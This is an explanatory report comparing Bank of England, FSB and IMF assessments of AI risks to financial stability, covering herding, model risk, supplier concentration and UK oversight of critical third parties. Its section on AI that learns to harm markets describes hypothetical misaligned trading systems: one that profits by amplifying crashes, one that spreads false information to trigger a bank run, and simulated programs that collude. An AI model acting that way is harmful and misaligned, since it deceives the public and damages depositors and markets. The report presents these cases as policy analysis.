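# How the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board and the IMF assess the risks of AI in finance

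## The three bodies, their reports and their evidence

Between October 2024 and April 2025, three public bodies published assessments of how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the stability of the financial system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) included a chapter on AI in capital markets in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international forum in which financial authorities coordinate their policies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 14 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), published on 9 April, gives the view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks after the stability of the UK financial system as a whole.

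The three bodies name largely the same risks: trading programs might all sell at once, many firms might depend on the same few suppliers of computing and AI models, and criminals might mount better cyberattacks. They differ in how much of finance they examined, what evidence they had and what they asked for. The IMF recommended specific measures, such as a review of the mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too fast. The FSB asked authorities to close gaps in their data and check whether existing rules suffice, while the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee mostly committed to closer monitoring. All three wrote more about the future than the present. IMF staff concluded that most current use of AI in capital markets extends older trends, and that bigger changes are "a medium- to long-term concern".

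Financial institutions have used AI in the form of machine learning for roughly 20 years, according to the IMF. Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, and institutions use them to spot fraud, price insurance and predict which borrowers will default. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is newer. Its best-known form is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FPC also looked ahead to AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions on their own.

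### What each body can do

Of the three bodies, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) covers the smallest area and has the most power. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) traces its creation to the reforms that followed the global financial crisis. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the committee normally has thirteen members. One of its two powers is to issue directions, but only over a specified set of tools. These include banks' capital requirements, which set the financial cushion a bank must hold against unexpected losses.

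The FPC can also make recommendations. It can address them to the two main UK regulators on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a regulator must follow a recommendation or publicly explain why it won't. These regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers for soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The FPC can make recommendations to other bodies too, and these can have large effects. For example, Parliament passed a law in 2023 on critical third parties (suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability) in response to a 2021 FPC recommendation. The FPC report on AI contains neither a direction nor a formal recommendation, which are the committee's strongest instruments.

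The FSB has no such instruments. It brings together national authorities and the international bodies that write financial standards, and the front matter of its report states that the FSB's decisions "shall not be binding". Each member has to put into effect at home whatever the members agree on. In keeping with this, the report suggests what authorities "may wish to" consider or assess.

The IMF monitors the economies and financial systems of its member countries, advises their governments and lends to those in difficulty. Eleven of its staff wrote the IMF chapter, which gives non-binding advice to financial authorities everywhere. Its advice is the most detailed of the three, perhaps because staff who cannot impose a measure can propose one more freely than a committee whose statements prompt regulators to act.

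### Systemic risk

All three bodies study systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and harms households and businesses, for example because banks cut lending or payments fail. Policy to limit this risk works at two levels. Microprudential policy aims to keep individual firms sound, for example by checking whether a bank holds enough capital or an insurer understands its own models, while macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole system resilient.

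The FPC points out that firms can each manage their own risks well and still do harm collectively, because a single firm often has neither the information nor the incentive to consider how its decisions affect others. Suppose twenty funds hold the same bond and each has a rule to sell if the price drops by 5%. An inspector who examined each fund separately would judge it prudent. But when the price drops by 5%, all twenty sell into the same market, and the price falls much further than the original bad news justified.

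The FPC separates two kinds of vulnerability. A "microfinancial" vulnerability is a weakness within one firm, such as a badly tested credit model. A "macrofinancial" vulnerability is a feature of the system that makes a shock worse, such as many banks using the same badly tested model. The FSB similarly defines a vulnerability as a property of the system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and can turn a shock into a disruption. Under these definitions, AI matters for stability if it makes the system respond worse to a crisis that began elsewhere. The FSB says the vulnerabilities it lists are not unique to AI.

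### What the reports cover

Each body grouped its main concerns under four headings.

| Body | Part of finance | Where | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Capital markets | Worldwide, including emerging markets | Speed and volatility under stress; opacity; reliance on a few suppliers; cyberattacks and market manipulation |
| Financial Stability Board | The whole sector | Worldwide | Reliance on a few suppliers; market correlations; cyberattacks; model risk, data quality and governance |
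| Bank of England (FPC) | Banks, insurers, markets and their AI suppliers | UK | AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions; AI in markets; supplier failures; cyberattacks |

Markets, suppliers and cyberattacks appear in every row. Model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, is a main concern for the FSB and the FPC, which both looked at lending and insurance. The IMF looked at trading and investment, and its main concerns include opacity instead. Its staff expect AI to move more activity to non-banks, such as hedge funds and trading firms, which face lighter requirements than banks to explain their models. The FPC also mentions a larger role for non-banks, but only among the longer-term effects that it judged too uncertain to assess for now. Those effects also include AI's impact on the wider economy, where lenders would lose money if AI ruined some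 of their borrowers' businesses.

The IMF is particularly interested in emerging markets. The people its staff interviewed widely saw generative AI as a chance for poorer countries to skip stages of financial development, with more access to credit and deeper local markets. The staff cautioned that these countries may adopt AI later and gain less from it if its fixed costs are high.

The bodies also define AI differently. The FPC uses a broad definition, the simulation of human intelligence by machines, which includes both older machine learning and generative AI. The FSB uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. IMF staff noticed that a broad definition would include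 simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and chose to concentrate on "more sophisticated AI". The chapter applies this distinction inconsistently. Its glossary counts neural networks and clustering algorithms as sophisticated, but the definitions for its interviews put both among the well-established methods.

Headline percentages of firms using AI make it hard to tell how far AI has spread, because they count a bank with a fifteen-year-old fraud detector the same as a bank that uses a language model to write its software.

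### How each body gathered its evidence

The FPC can draw on what regulators see inside firms. PRA and FCA supervisors question the firms they oversee, Bank staff talk to traders, and the committee has regulatory and commercial data on markets. Based on supervisors' reports, the FPC judged that the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall, although some lenders already used it to screen and score applicants and set prices. Bank staff consulted hedge funds and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, for a separate account of automated trading. The FPC also expected to draw on the AI Consortium, a forum for regulators and industry that the Bank of England and the FCA set up in May 2025, after the report came out.

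The FPC acknowledges that even this access has a limit. Firms use AI as one input among many in their internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the market prices and balance-sheet measures that the committee normally watches.

The FSB collected less evidence first-hand. It assessed its members' experience, reviewed the existing literature and met with industry and officials, including at a joint roundtable with the OECD. It acknowledges that national data on AI use, where they exist, tend to be "irregular snapshots" of narrow groups of institutions, and that authorities know even less about firms they regulate lightly or not at all. These are often the hedge funds and trading firms that matter most for the market risks.

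To make up for the lack of data, IMF staff held many meetings and obtained detailed responses from 27 stakeholders who work directly with AI. The participants included asset managers, banks and dealers, exchanges and other market infrastructure firms, academics, AI vendors and rating agencies, and no group made up more than 28% of them. The conversations covered current uses of AI in investing, the prospects for autonomous trading, possible systemic risks and the guidance that firms expected from regulators. When staff asked everyone the same question, they counted the answers. They also consulted 10 capital market supervisors from advanced and emerging economies and added data on patents, hiring and trading patterns.

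The IMF rightly calls its interviews with 27 well-placed people a "qualitative assessment". The interviewees can say a good deal about what firms are trying out and what worries them, but they can't show how common a practice is. They may also have reason to present a practice favourably, because vendors sell AI and asset managers would rather not describe their own strategies as a danger to the market.

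### The AI Survey

The AI Survey, which the Bank and the FCA ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, is the closest thing to a regular measurement. It asks UK financial firms what they use or plan to use AI for, and which benefits and risks they see.

The FPC relied on the third edition. Tech Monitor reported that 118 firms answered it, including UK and international banks, insurers, non-bank lenders and market infrastructure firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were using AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. Insurers had the highest share, at 95%. Most of the activity was routine. According to the FPC report, 72% of firms used or planned to use AI to streamline internal processes, and 64% to detect fraud.

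The Bank of England has since published a fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), dated 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems firms reported.

Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. While 46% of the firms had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% used or expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. The FPC report also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy from the 2024 survey, but that was a share of AI use cases,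 not firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same.

The FSB cautioned in a footnote against treating the sample in the survey's first two editions as representative of UK finance. Participation was voluntary, and 63% of the firms approached in 2019 and 58% of those approached in 2022 did not respond. Larger firms were over-represented among those that did. Firms with something to report on AI are presumably also more willing to complete a questionnaire about it. The 2026 edition was also voluntary, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to take part before it closed on 31 July.

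Adoption figures also depend on the question asked. The FSB reports that 72% of firms were adopting machine learning in 2022, while the Bank now puts AI use that year at 58%. The gap equals the 14% of firms that had plans but no system in use. The FSB also compares these surveys with a US government survey of the whole economy, in which fewer than 7% of financial firms had adopted any of five AI-related technologies in producing their goods and services as of June 2024. One possible explanation for the difference, according to the FSB, is that firms feel pressure to be seen adopting AI.

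The Bank and the FCA warn, as DIGIT notes, that changes in their survey's respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. Readers can safely conclude that AI use among the larger UK firms is widespread and growing, but the rise from 75% to 86% does not measure how fast it is growing.

### Who cites whom

The three official bodies reached similar conclusions within six months, but they read and used each other's work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked independently.

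The FSB report takes adoption rates from the Bank's surveys. It also cites the 2022 survey for several statements about practice, such as the move by some lenders from traditional credit scoring to machine learning for personal loans. It cites the record of an FPC meeting as evidence that UK firms were trying out language models cautiously, and it takes its estimate of the financial sector's future spending on AI from the IMF.

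The IMF chapter cites a Bank letter of April 2024 to support its advice that critical suppliers be defined broadly enough to capture widespread reliance on common AI models. It also cites the FSB report, then unpublished, to define a technical term. The FPC wrote last and drew on both the IMF chapter and the FSB report. It took from the IMF the finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, and from the FSB the counterargument that investment products tailored to each client might make markets less correlated. The FPC and the IMF also cite some of the same academic work, including a 2020 paper on deep learning and financial stability by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey. The Bank and the IMF are both members of the FSB.

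Because the three bodies draw on each other's work, their agreement should not be counted as three independent findings. Officials are right to read each other's work, and the shared conclusions may still be correct. The IMF's interviews and market data are one independent source, and the Bank's survey and supervisory knowledge are another. The FSB adds the judgement of its members, including the Bank, but much less new data. Even the two independent sources partly overlap on herding, the tendency of firms to crowd into the same trades. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) cited the IMF's interviews as evidence that market participants rank herding as the top risk from generative AI.

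## How AI could cause or amplify market shocks

Herding does the most damage when firms have invested borrowed money. All three bodies describe roughly the same sequence. Many firms rely on the same AI models or data, so they end up with correlated positions, meaning similar holdings that gain and lose value together. When bad news lowers the price of those holdings, firms that have borrowed must sell to keep their debts in proportion to their assets. Their sales lower prices again and force more sales, a process economists call a fire sale.

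A hypothetical fund with 100 of its own capital and 400 of debt holds assets worth 500, so its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 5. If the assets lose 4% of their value, or 20, the fund still owes 400, so its capital falls to 80 and its leverage rises to 6 (480 divided by 80). To return to 5, it can hold only 400 of assets, so it must sell 80, four times its loss, and use the money to repay debt. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L must sell L − 1 times whatever it loses.

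Now suppose ten such funds use the same model and hold the same assets. Together they sell 800 at once. If that pushes the price down by another 2%, each fund loses 8 on its remaining 400 and must sell a further 32. How far the price falls depends on whether anyone is willing to buy. Common models are dangerous because they remove potential buyers. If the ten funds used different models, some would hold other assets, and some might see the lower price as a bargain.

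This sequence can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes highly leveraged hedge funds pursuing similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts suggested to the Bank that selling by these funds had helped push up interest rates on French government debt, although the effects on other markets were limited. AI might make such episodes more frequent or more severe.

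### Why firms might share a model

The Financial Stability Board gives four reasons why firms might come to depend on the same models and data. They may copy one another. A supplier's model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users. Only a few models or data sources may be good enough. And because suppliers often keep their training data secret, firms that think they have chosen different models may be relying on the same data. A shock to firms that share models and data could then affect them as if they were a single institution.

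Hidden overlap is especially likely with large language models. Most have the same basic design, and developers train many of them partly on the same web text. The FSB expects little effect on markets if firms use these models to draft documents and look things up, but a potentially large one if firms use them to devise investment strategies.

So far, the firms that trade most heavily by computer don't fit this picture well. According to the Bank of England's FPC, hedge funds and principal trading firms tend to build their models in-house. Their experiments have generally found no single technique that beats the others across a range of tasks, so they have little reason to converge on one. When they use neural networks, which learn patterns through layers of connected calculations, they mostly run them within fixed rules and with a person involved. Some are experimenting with networks that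 could trade on their own, but these need more good data than many markets can supply and may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data. Firms have their own reasons to be careful, since they could lose a great deal of money without understanding why.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the FPC, argues that this variety may not last. In his account, investors move their money to whichever trading program performs best, and the rest lose funding. Once firms agree on the best design and their models can take in all the readable data, nobody has a financial incentive to pay for a different approach. As more money goes into the same trades, each trade earns less, so funds borrow more to keep up their returns.

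Hall saw something similar in the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to pursue the same sorts of trades as Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. The fund nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. Hall calls his forecast for AI an intuition, and thinks new models may well make markets more diverse at first. He may also underestimate the rewards for trading differently from the crowd, since a fund that can predict the crowd's mistakes can profit from them.

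### When buyers disappear

IMF staff worry that automated buyers will withdraw just when sellers need them. Firms often program trading algorithms to cut their risk or shut down when prices swing violently, especially if the pattern is new to the algorithm. In a Dutch survey of energy traders, 14 of 15 capped the positions their algorithms could take. If many such limits take effect at once, the market loses its buyers.

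The IMF found some signs of this in US share trading. High-frequency traders constantly place and cancel orders, and cancellations fall relative to completed trades when investors expect large price swings. The rate of hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price when few others are trading, rises at the same time. Both patterns suggest that trading becomes harder under stress, but they concern algorithmic trading in general. The chapter's evidence on AI-driven strategies comes from interviewees, who said that firms apply the same limits to them.

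The FSB similarly warns that "kill switches", which let a firm turn off its automated systems, could deepen a crisis if many firms used them at once in extreme conditions. Companies also increasingly have access to semi-automated services for managing their cash, and the FSB says these could move deposits out of a bank as soon as bad news appeared.

The IMF expects non-banks, which already hold over half of the world's financial assets, to do more of this trading. Its staff also expect more efficient markets to leave traders with thinner profit margins, which would encourage them to borrow more. Hall describes the same link between competition and leverage.

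Each report also allows that AI could make markets calmer:

- The FSB points to strategies tailored to each client, and to easier market access that could bring in more varied investors.
- The FPC expects better use of data to improve risk management, so that price falls catch out fewer leveraged firms.
- IMF staff think AI algorithms might cope with a wider range of conditions than older ones and so keep trading under stress.

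The IMF has some evidence that earlier automation calmed markets. In its data on 235 stocks from 2007 to 2024, sudden jumps in the price of a single stock became rarer. Algorithmic trading may have contributed, but markets also changed in many other ways over those 17 years.

The IMF also lists more frequent and automated management of leveraged positions as a possible benefit. This would help if it led funds to borrow less in calm times. But the ten funds in the example sell 800 at once because they all manage their leverage perfectly.

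### What the IMF measured

Of the three reports, only the IMF chapter includes original tests of whether AI is already changing markets, and the results are suggestive at best.

IMF staff searched an international database for patent filings about high-frequency or algorithmic trading and found that a growing share mentioned AI or machine learning. They sorted the patents by subject, so the count can include filings by banks, software companies and universities as well as trading firms. The Bank of England's FPC, citing a share of more than half, described them as patents filed by trading firms. The figure shows that inventors of trading technology are interested in AI, but it doesn't show what trading firms are doing. The numbers are also small, at no more than 80 filings a year. They may count an invention more than once if it was filed in several countries, and they include applications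 that may never be granted.

Job advertisements give a weaker signal. AI terms appeared in 4.5% of US postings for traders, portfolio managers and similar roles in 2019, 6.6% in 2022 and 4.9% in 2023.

The IMF also looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investment funds whose shares trade on an exchange. ETFs that use AI to choose their holdings replaced more of those holdings each year than other ETFs. Three of them traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which is some evidence that AI-run funds could add to price swings in a crisis. But AI-run ETFs held less than $1 billion altogether, far too little to move the US stock market. Turnover also doesn't show whether the three funds were selling the same shares at the same time, which herding requires. By contrast, a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, cited in a footnote to the chapter, found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less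 than funds run by people.

The IMF tested speed using the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, which are long and complex. Staff compared how US share prices moved in the first 45 seconds after publication with how they had moved after 15 minutes. If traders interpret the minutes well, the early movement should resemble the later one. The two were more alike after the introduction of large language models than before.

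There were only 15 events in each period, because staff left out releases after which prices moved by 0.2% or less. Staff divided the periods at 2017, when researchers published the design that underlies today's language models, which is an odd choice because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Few traders can have had a capable language model to read the minutes in 2018, so part of the change probably came from other improvements in automated trading. A faster and more accurate reaction is also normally good for a market. The result is evidence that prices adjust faster, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they would fall further in a crisis.

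### AI that learns to harm markets

In a fire sale, firms harm markets by selling assets to protect themselves. The three bodies also consider the risk that AI systems might harm markets because doing so is profitable, even if nobody has told them to.

The Bank of England's FPC warns that trading models might learn that periods of stress are more profitable, and then act to make stress more likely. Hall described this a year earlier using two imaginary trading programs. One of them, "Val", estimates what assets are worth, but may fail suddenly. Hall compares it to an image-recognition network that correctly identified a panda, but confidently called it a gibbon after researchers made changes too small for people to see. A tiny change in market prices might likewise switch Val from buying to heavy selling.

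In Hall's thought experiment about future systems, a trading program called "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do. It does well when others have to sell quickly, so a version that learned only to maximise profit might start to amplify shocks, for example by selling into a falling market. Nobody would notice this behaviour on a normal day. A fund that profited from the mistakes of a widely used model would have a program much like Flo, so different strategies do not guarantee a stable market. Hall says he sees no such risks in the market today.

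The Financial Stability Board discusses misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that do not work as intended or within the law. In its example, a system with the goal of maximising profit bets that a bank's share price will fall, then spreads false information to start a run on the bank. Unlike Flo, which needs only to trade, this system must also be able to publish information and persuade depositors.

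The IMF concentrates on collusion and manipulation, for which there are at least simulations. In one by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, trading programs learned to keep their profits high without communicating. Hall reports that in some settings they earned almost as much as a full cartel would. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to retaliate after a price movement, which discouraged each of them from competing harder. When there was a lot of noise, they learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases, prices carried less information and trading became harder. The FSB cites the same simulation, so several official accounts share this one piece of evidence.

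The IMF also reports a simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu. Markus Pelger was an external adviser to the IMF chapter. In the simulation, one trading program has better information than its rivals and an eighth of the market's buying power, and the rivals split the rest equally. The fewer rivals it has, the more easily it can push the price away from the asset's real value, and it is most likely to start a self-reinforcing price bubble when it has two. The danger therefore seems greatest in markets with few participants.

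Collusion therefore has the best evidence of the three accounts, but it mainly makes markets less efficient. It would threaten stability less directly, for example if a few dominant programs made the market more fragile. A program that deliberately worsened a crash would do more damage, but the reports describe no experiment in which one did.

### Experiments with AI traders

Later simulations give the herding account mixed support, because different kinds of AI behave differently. Investors that learn by trial and error can withdraw too much money when there is a risk of default, which makes a fragile situation worse. Investors run by language models seem to understand the situation better, but their beliefs vary more, which makes them harder to predict and less likely to act together.

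The Bank of England has begun its own tests. In April 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden disputed the committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and wrote that it was running simulations focused on herding that could make sell-offs worse.

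One of these efforts is a joint experiment with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, has language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market. It compares their choices with those of managers that follow simple rules, and tests which conditions make the choices more or less alike. The BIS project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results, so it is not yet evidence for or against the FPC's account.

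There is little evidence from real trading either. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents might amplify price swings if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC returned to this in November and examined how agents at different institutions might interact.

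The Bank of England's November report also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually or in groups. These incidents make the FSB's concern about misalignment more credible in general, but the report links them mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures. They are not evidence that agents have destabilised a market.

### A fall in AI shares or losses on AI debt

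The three reports treat AI almost entirely as a tool that financial firms and criminals use. Since late 2025, officials have also worried about AI as an investment. Even if no fund used AI to trade, share prices could fall sharply if AI companies earn less than investors expect, and lenders could lose money on the data centres they have financed.

The FPC began with share prices, pointing out that five technology companies made up 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies (MNI, *BOE FPC Highlights Risks From Tech Equities Overvaluation*). In December 2025 it warned of a "sharp correction" and compared US share valuations to those before the dotcom bubble burst (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*).

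The IMF was calmer about the consequences. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters in October 2025 that the AI boom might end in a bust like the dotcom crash, but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis. His main reason was that companies had not financed the boom with debt. Shareholders would lose money, but the losses would not necessarily spread to banks.

That reason has weakened. Breeden recounts that in April 2026 the FPC found large technology companies were still paying for most AI infrastructure from their own cash and equity, but that their debt was rising rapidly and in complex new forms. The FPC concluded that a fall in AI-related asset prices could increasingly affect financial stability. By November, the Bank expected bond issues by the largest data-centre companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale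 and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

The November Bank of England report calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the same maker's chips. Sales then look strong, but trouble at either company hurts both. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise warns that circular financing makes it hard to judge the real demand for AI.

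The FPC still considers the UK system resilient, and expectations about AI companies' earnings swung repeatedly during 2026 without causing a crisis. But according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee found in July that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly. If AI shares fell far enough, investors who had borrowed to buy them would have to sell, like the ten funds in the example.

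## Faulty models, shared suppliers and cyberattacks

AI could also harm the financial system through problems inside firms, without any sudden fall in market prices. A bank might base its lending on a faulty model, lose a service when a supplier has an outage, or suffer a cyberattack. One firm can usually survive such trouble, but the three bodies worry that it could hit many firms together or stop a service that everyone else needs.

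### Faulty models in lending and insurance

The Bank of England's FPC explains how a bad model could become a systemic problem. In its scenario, many firms build their models from the same open-source components or data libraries, one of which contains an unnoticed error. The error makes the firms misjudge certain risks, so they might charge too little for some loans and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. When those borrowers fail to repay, several large firms lose money at the same time and cut lending to households and businesses. The problem can spread further if people lose confidence in other firms.

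Suppose a bank has loans of 1,000 and capital of 80, or 8% of its loans, which is the minimum it is willing to hold. Its model predicts losses of 10, and it sets its interest rates to cover them. If it actually loses 40, the extra 30 reduces its capital to 50. At 8%, that supports only 625 of lending, so the bank must raise new capital or cut its lending by more than a third. Its customers can borrow from other banks, unless those banks used the same faulty component and may have to cut their lending too.

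Some lenders also use AI for provisioning, which means setting money aside for loans that may go bad. If the same error affects both pricing and provisioning, a bank will charge too little for its loans and set aside too little for the losses.

The FPC compares its scenario to the global financial crisis of 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk and helped inflate a debt bubble. Securitisation, or bundling loans into tradable investments, had changed the risks they were taking. The comparison shows that firms can do enormous damage when they all make the same mistake about credit, but not that AI makes such a mistake more likely. The FPC cites no case in which a shared AI model has caused lending losses.

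A mortgage lender may also take years to discover that its model is bad, whereas a trading firm with a bad model may lose money the same day. IMF staff warn that the data behind AI models may not cover a full financial cycle. A model trained only on data from good years has no examples of large numbers of borrowers defaulting at once. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, but both the IMF and the FSB caution that it may represent rare, extreme events poorly.

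Otherwise the IMF has little to add here, because bank lending lies outside its chapter's focus.

The FSB focuses on why firms may fail to catch a bad model. A bank can check an ordinary credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did, but a large language model produces text, which is harder to check. Large language models also hallucinate, giving false answers that sound confident, and staff may not notice. Firms normally check the quality of a model's training data as part of managing model risk, but the developers of ready-made models often don't disclose the data they used. Few people outside the development team may understand a complex model well enough to challenge it. These problems are worst in a crisis, when models are more likely to be wrong and firms have the least time to work out why.

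The FSB presents model risk mainly as a danger to firms with weak governance. The FPC rightly treats the danger as wider, because even a well-governed bank can't see that its competitors have used the same faulty component.

According to the FPC, about half of respondents to the 2024 AI Survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. About 55% of AI use cases involved a degree of automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous.

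Firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance, so the first figure is probably not too high. But "partial understanding" could describe both a bank that can't inspect a chatbot's training data and one that doesn't understand how it approves mortgages. The automation figure also combines minor office tasks with major financial decisions. Neither figure measures how much lending depends on models that the lender doesn't understand.

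Problems may appear sooner in insurance than in lending, because insurers were further ahead in using AI in 2025. They already used AI-based models widely to set prices and decide whom to cover. Telematics, which records how customers drive, was also common among car insurers. The FPC points out that customers wrongly refused by a biased model could bring legal claims, and that it may be hard to establish who is liable for a decision made by AI.

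UK firms must already follow rules on models, data and the treatment of customers, and a separate regime holds senior managers personally accountable. The FPC wants to make sure these rules remain sufficient as firms let AI agents do more.

### When a supplier's outage matters

A breakdown at an AI supplier threatens financial stability only if firms need the service for something important and can't quickly replace it. The FSB calls these factors criticality and substitutability. Staff can read documents themselves if a program that summarises them stops working for a day. But if a program that checks every payment for fraud stops, a bank without a backup has to delay the payments or send them unchecked. Replacing a model can be slow and expensive when a firm has designed its systems around it.

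The FSB found that some firms may already use AI in critical operations, but it lacked the data to tell how much those operations depend on AI. It also noted that banks increasingly use AI to write software, perhaps soon including the programs that run payments and loans. If most banks came to rely on the same few coding tools, they would share a weakness even if they didn't use AI to process the payments themselves.

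The FSB examined concentration at three stages of the supply chain for large language models: hardware, cloud services and model training. It found the most concentration in hardware, where a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of specialised chips. Model training was the most competitive stage, with several firms producing rival models.

Cloud services seem a more urgent concern than chip manufacturing, even though chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. When a cloud company goes down, its customers can lose their services within minutes. If a chip manufacturer had to close its factories, banks and their suppliers would struggle to expand, but the chips they already had would keep working.

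Competition between models also reduces dependence on suppliers less than it appears to, because a bank that switches models may still rely on the same data centres. Many firms get their models through a cloud company, and some cloud companies train models too. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that competition in hardware had increased since its 2024 report, but that global technology companies were controlling more parts of the supply chain. Greater competition makes hardware suppliers easier to replace, but when one company controls more of the supply chain, its failure is more likely to affect several services at once.

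Firms can partly protect themselves by running an open model on their own computers. One large financial institution told the FSB's roundtable with the OECD that it did this with small language models. Smaller firms may not have the money or staff to do this. The IMF expects the high fixed costs of sophisticated AI to push them towards outside suppliers, which they may then find hard to leave.

IMF staff compare the possible failure of the main AI providers to the failure of a clearing house, an institution that stands between the buyer and seller in a trade and pays if one of them can't. Both serve many firms at once, but only the clearing house guarantees trades, so its collapse may leave its members with large financial losses. The comparison fits a long cloud outage better than one lasting an afternoon, especially if the outage prevented traders from managing their positions in a falling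 market.

The IMF also reports that disruptions to cloud services rose 54%, from 133.5 hours in 2022 to 205.3 hours in 2023. The figures come from Parametrix, an insurance firm, and include severe slowdowns as well as complete outages. They are good evidence that cloud services break down regularly, but two years of data are weak evidence of a trend. They also cover cloud computing in general, so they don't show how often banks lost an important service or whether AI was involved.

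The FPC describes a possible serious case in which banks rely on outside AI models to deal with customers, one or more of the main models fail, and many banks can't make urgent payments. As a precedent, the committee cites the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a flawed update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike temporarily interrupted important banking and payment services. The cause was ordinary software rather than an AI model, but the outage is stronger evidence than the IMF's totals because one supplier's mistake actually stopped services at several institutions. It also shows that the system can withstand a short interruption.

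UK firms have become more dependent on outside AI. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* records that third parties supplied a third of all AI use cases in the 2024 survey, up from 17% in 2022. More recently, Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported on a Bank and FCA survey of the systems that matter most. The 53% can't be compared directly with the earlier third, which covered all AI uses, but it is more relevant to the FSB's first condition because it suggests that firms now use outside AI for important work. Even firms that build their own models often run them in the cloud and buy the data to train them.

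### The UK's critical third parties

Financial regulators normally supervise banks and leave the banks to manage their own suppliers. The UK's critical third party regime lets regulators oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA then write and enforce the rules for those suppliers and investigate when necessary (HM Treasury, 2024).

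The rules came into force on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it, and no designation took effect for the next 18 months. The Treasury named the first four suppliers in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026): the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026.

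The Treasury added five more in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is best known as an asset manager, but it also supplies other institutions with Aladdin, a platform for managing investments.

A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* adds that the supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which resemble the broad principles that financial firms already follow. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* lists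 more detailed requirements, including rules on the supplier's own supply chain. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers carefully and planning for failures.

By late November 2026 the Treasury had designated the largest cloud companies, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft sell AI through their cloud services, but designating a cloud company doesn't automatically bring every model it offers under supervision, because oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

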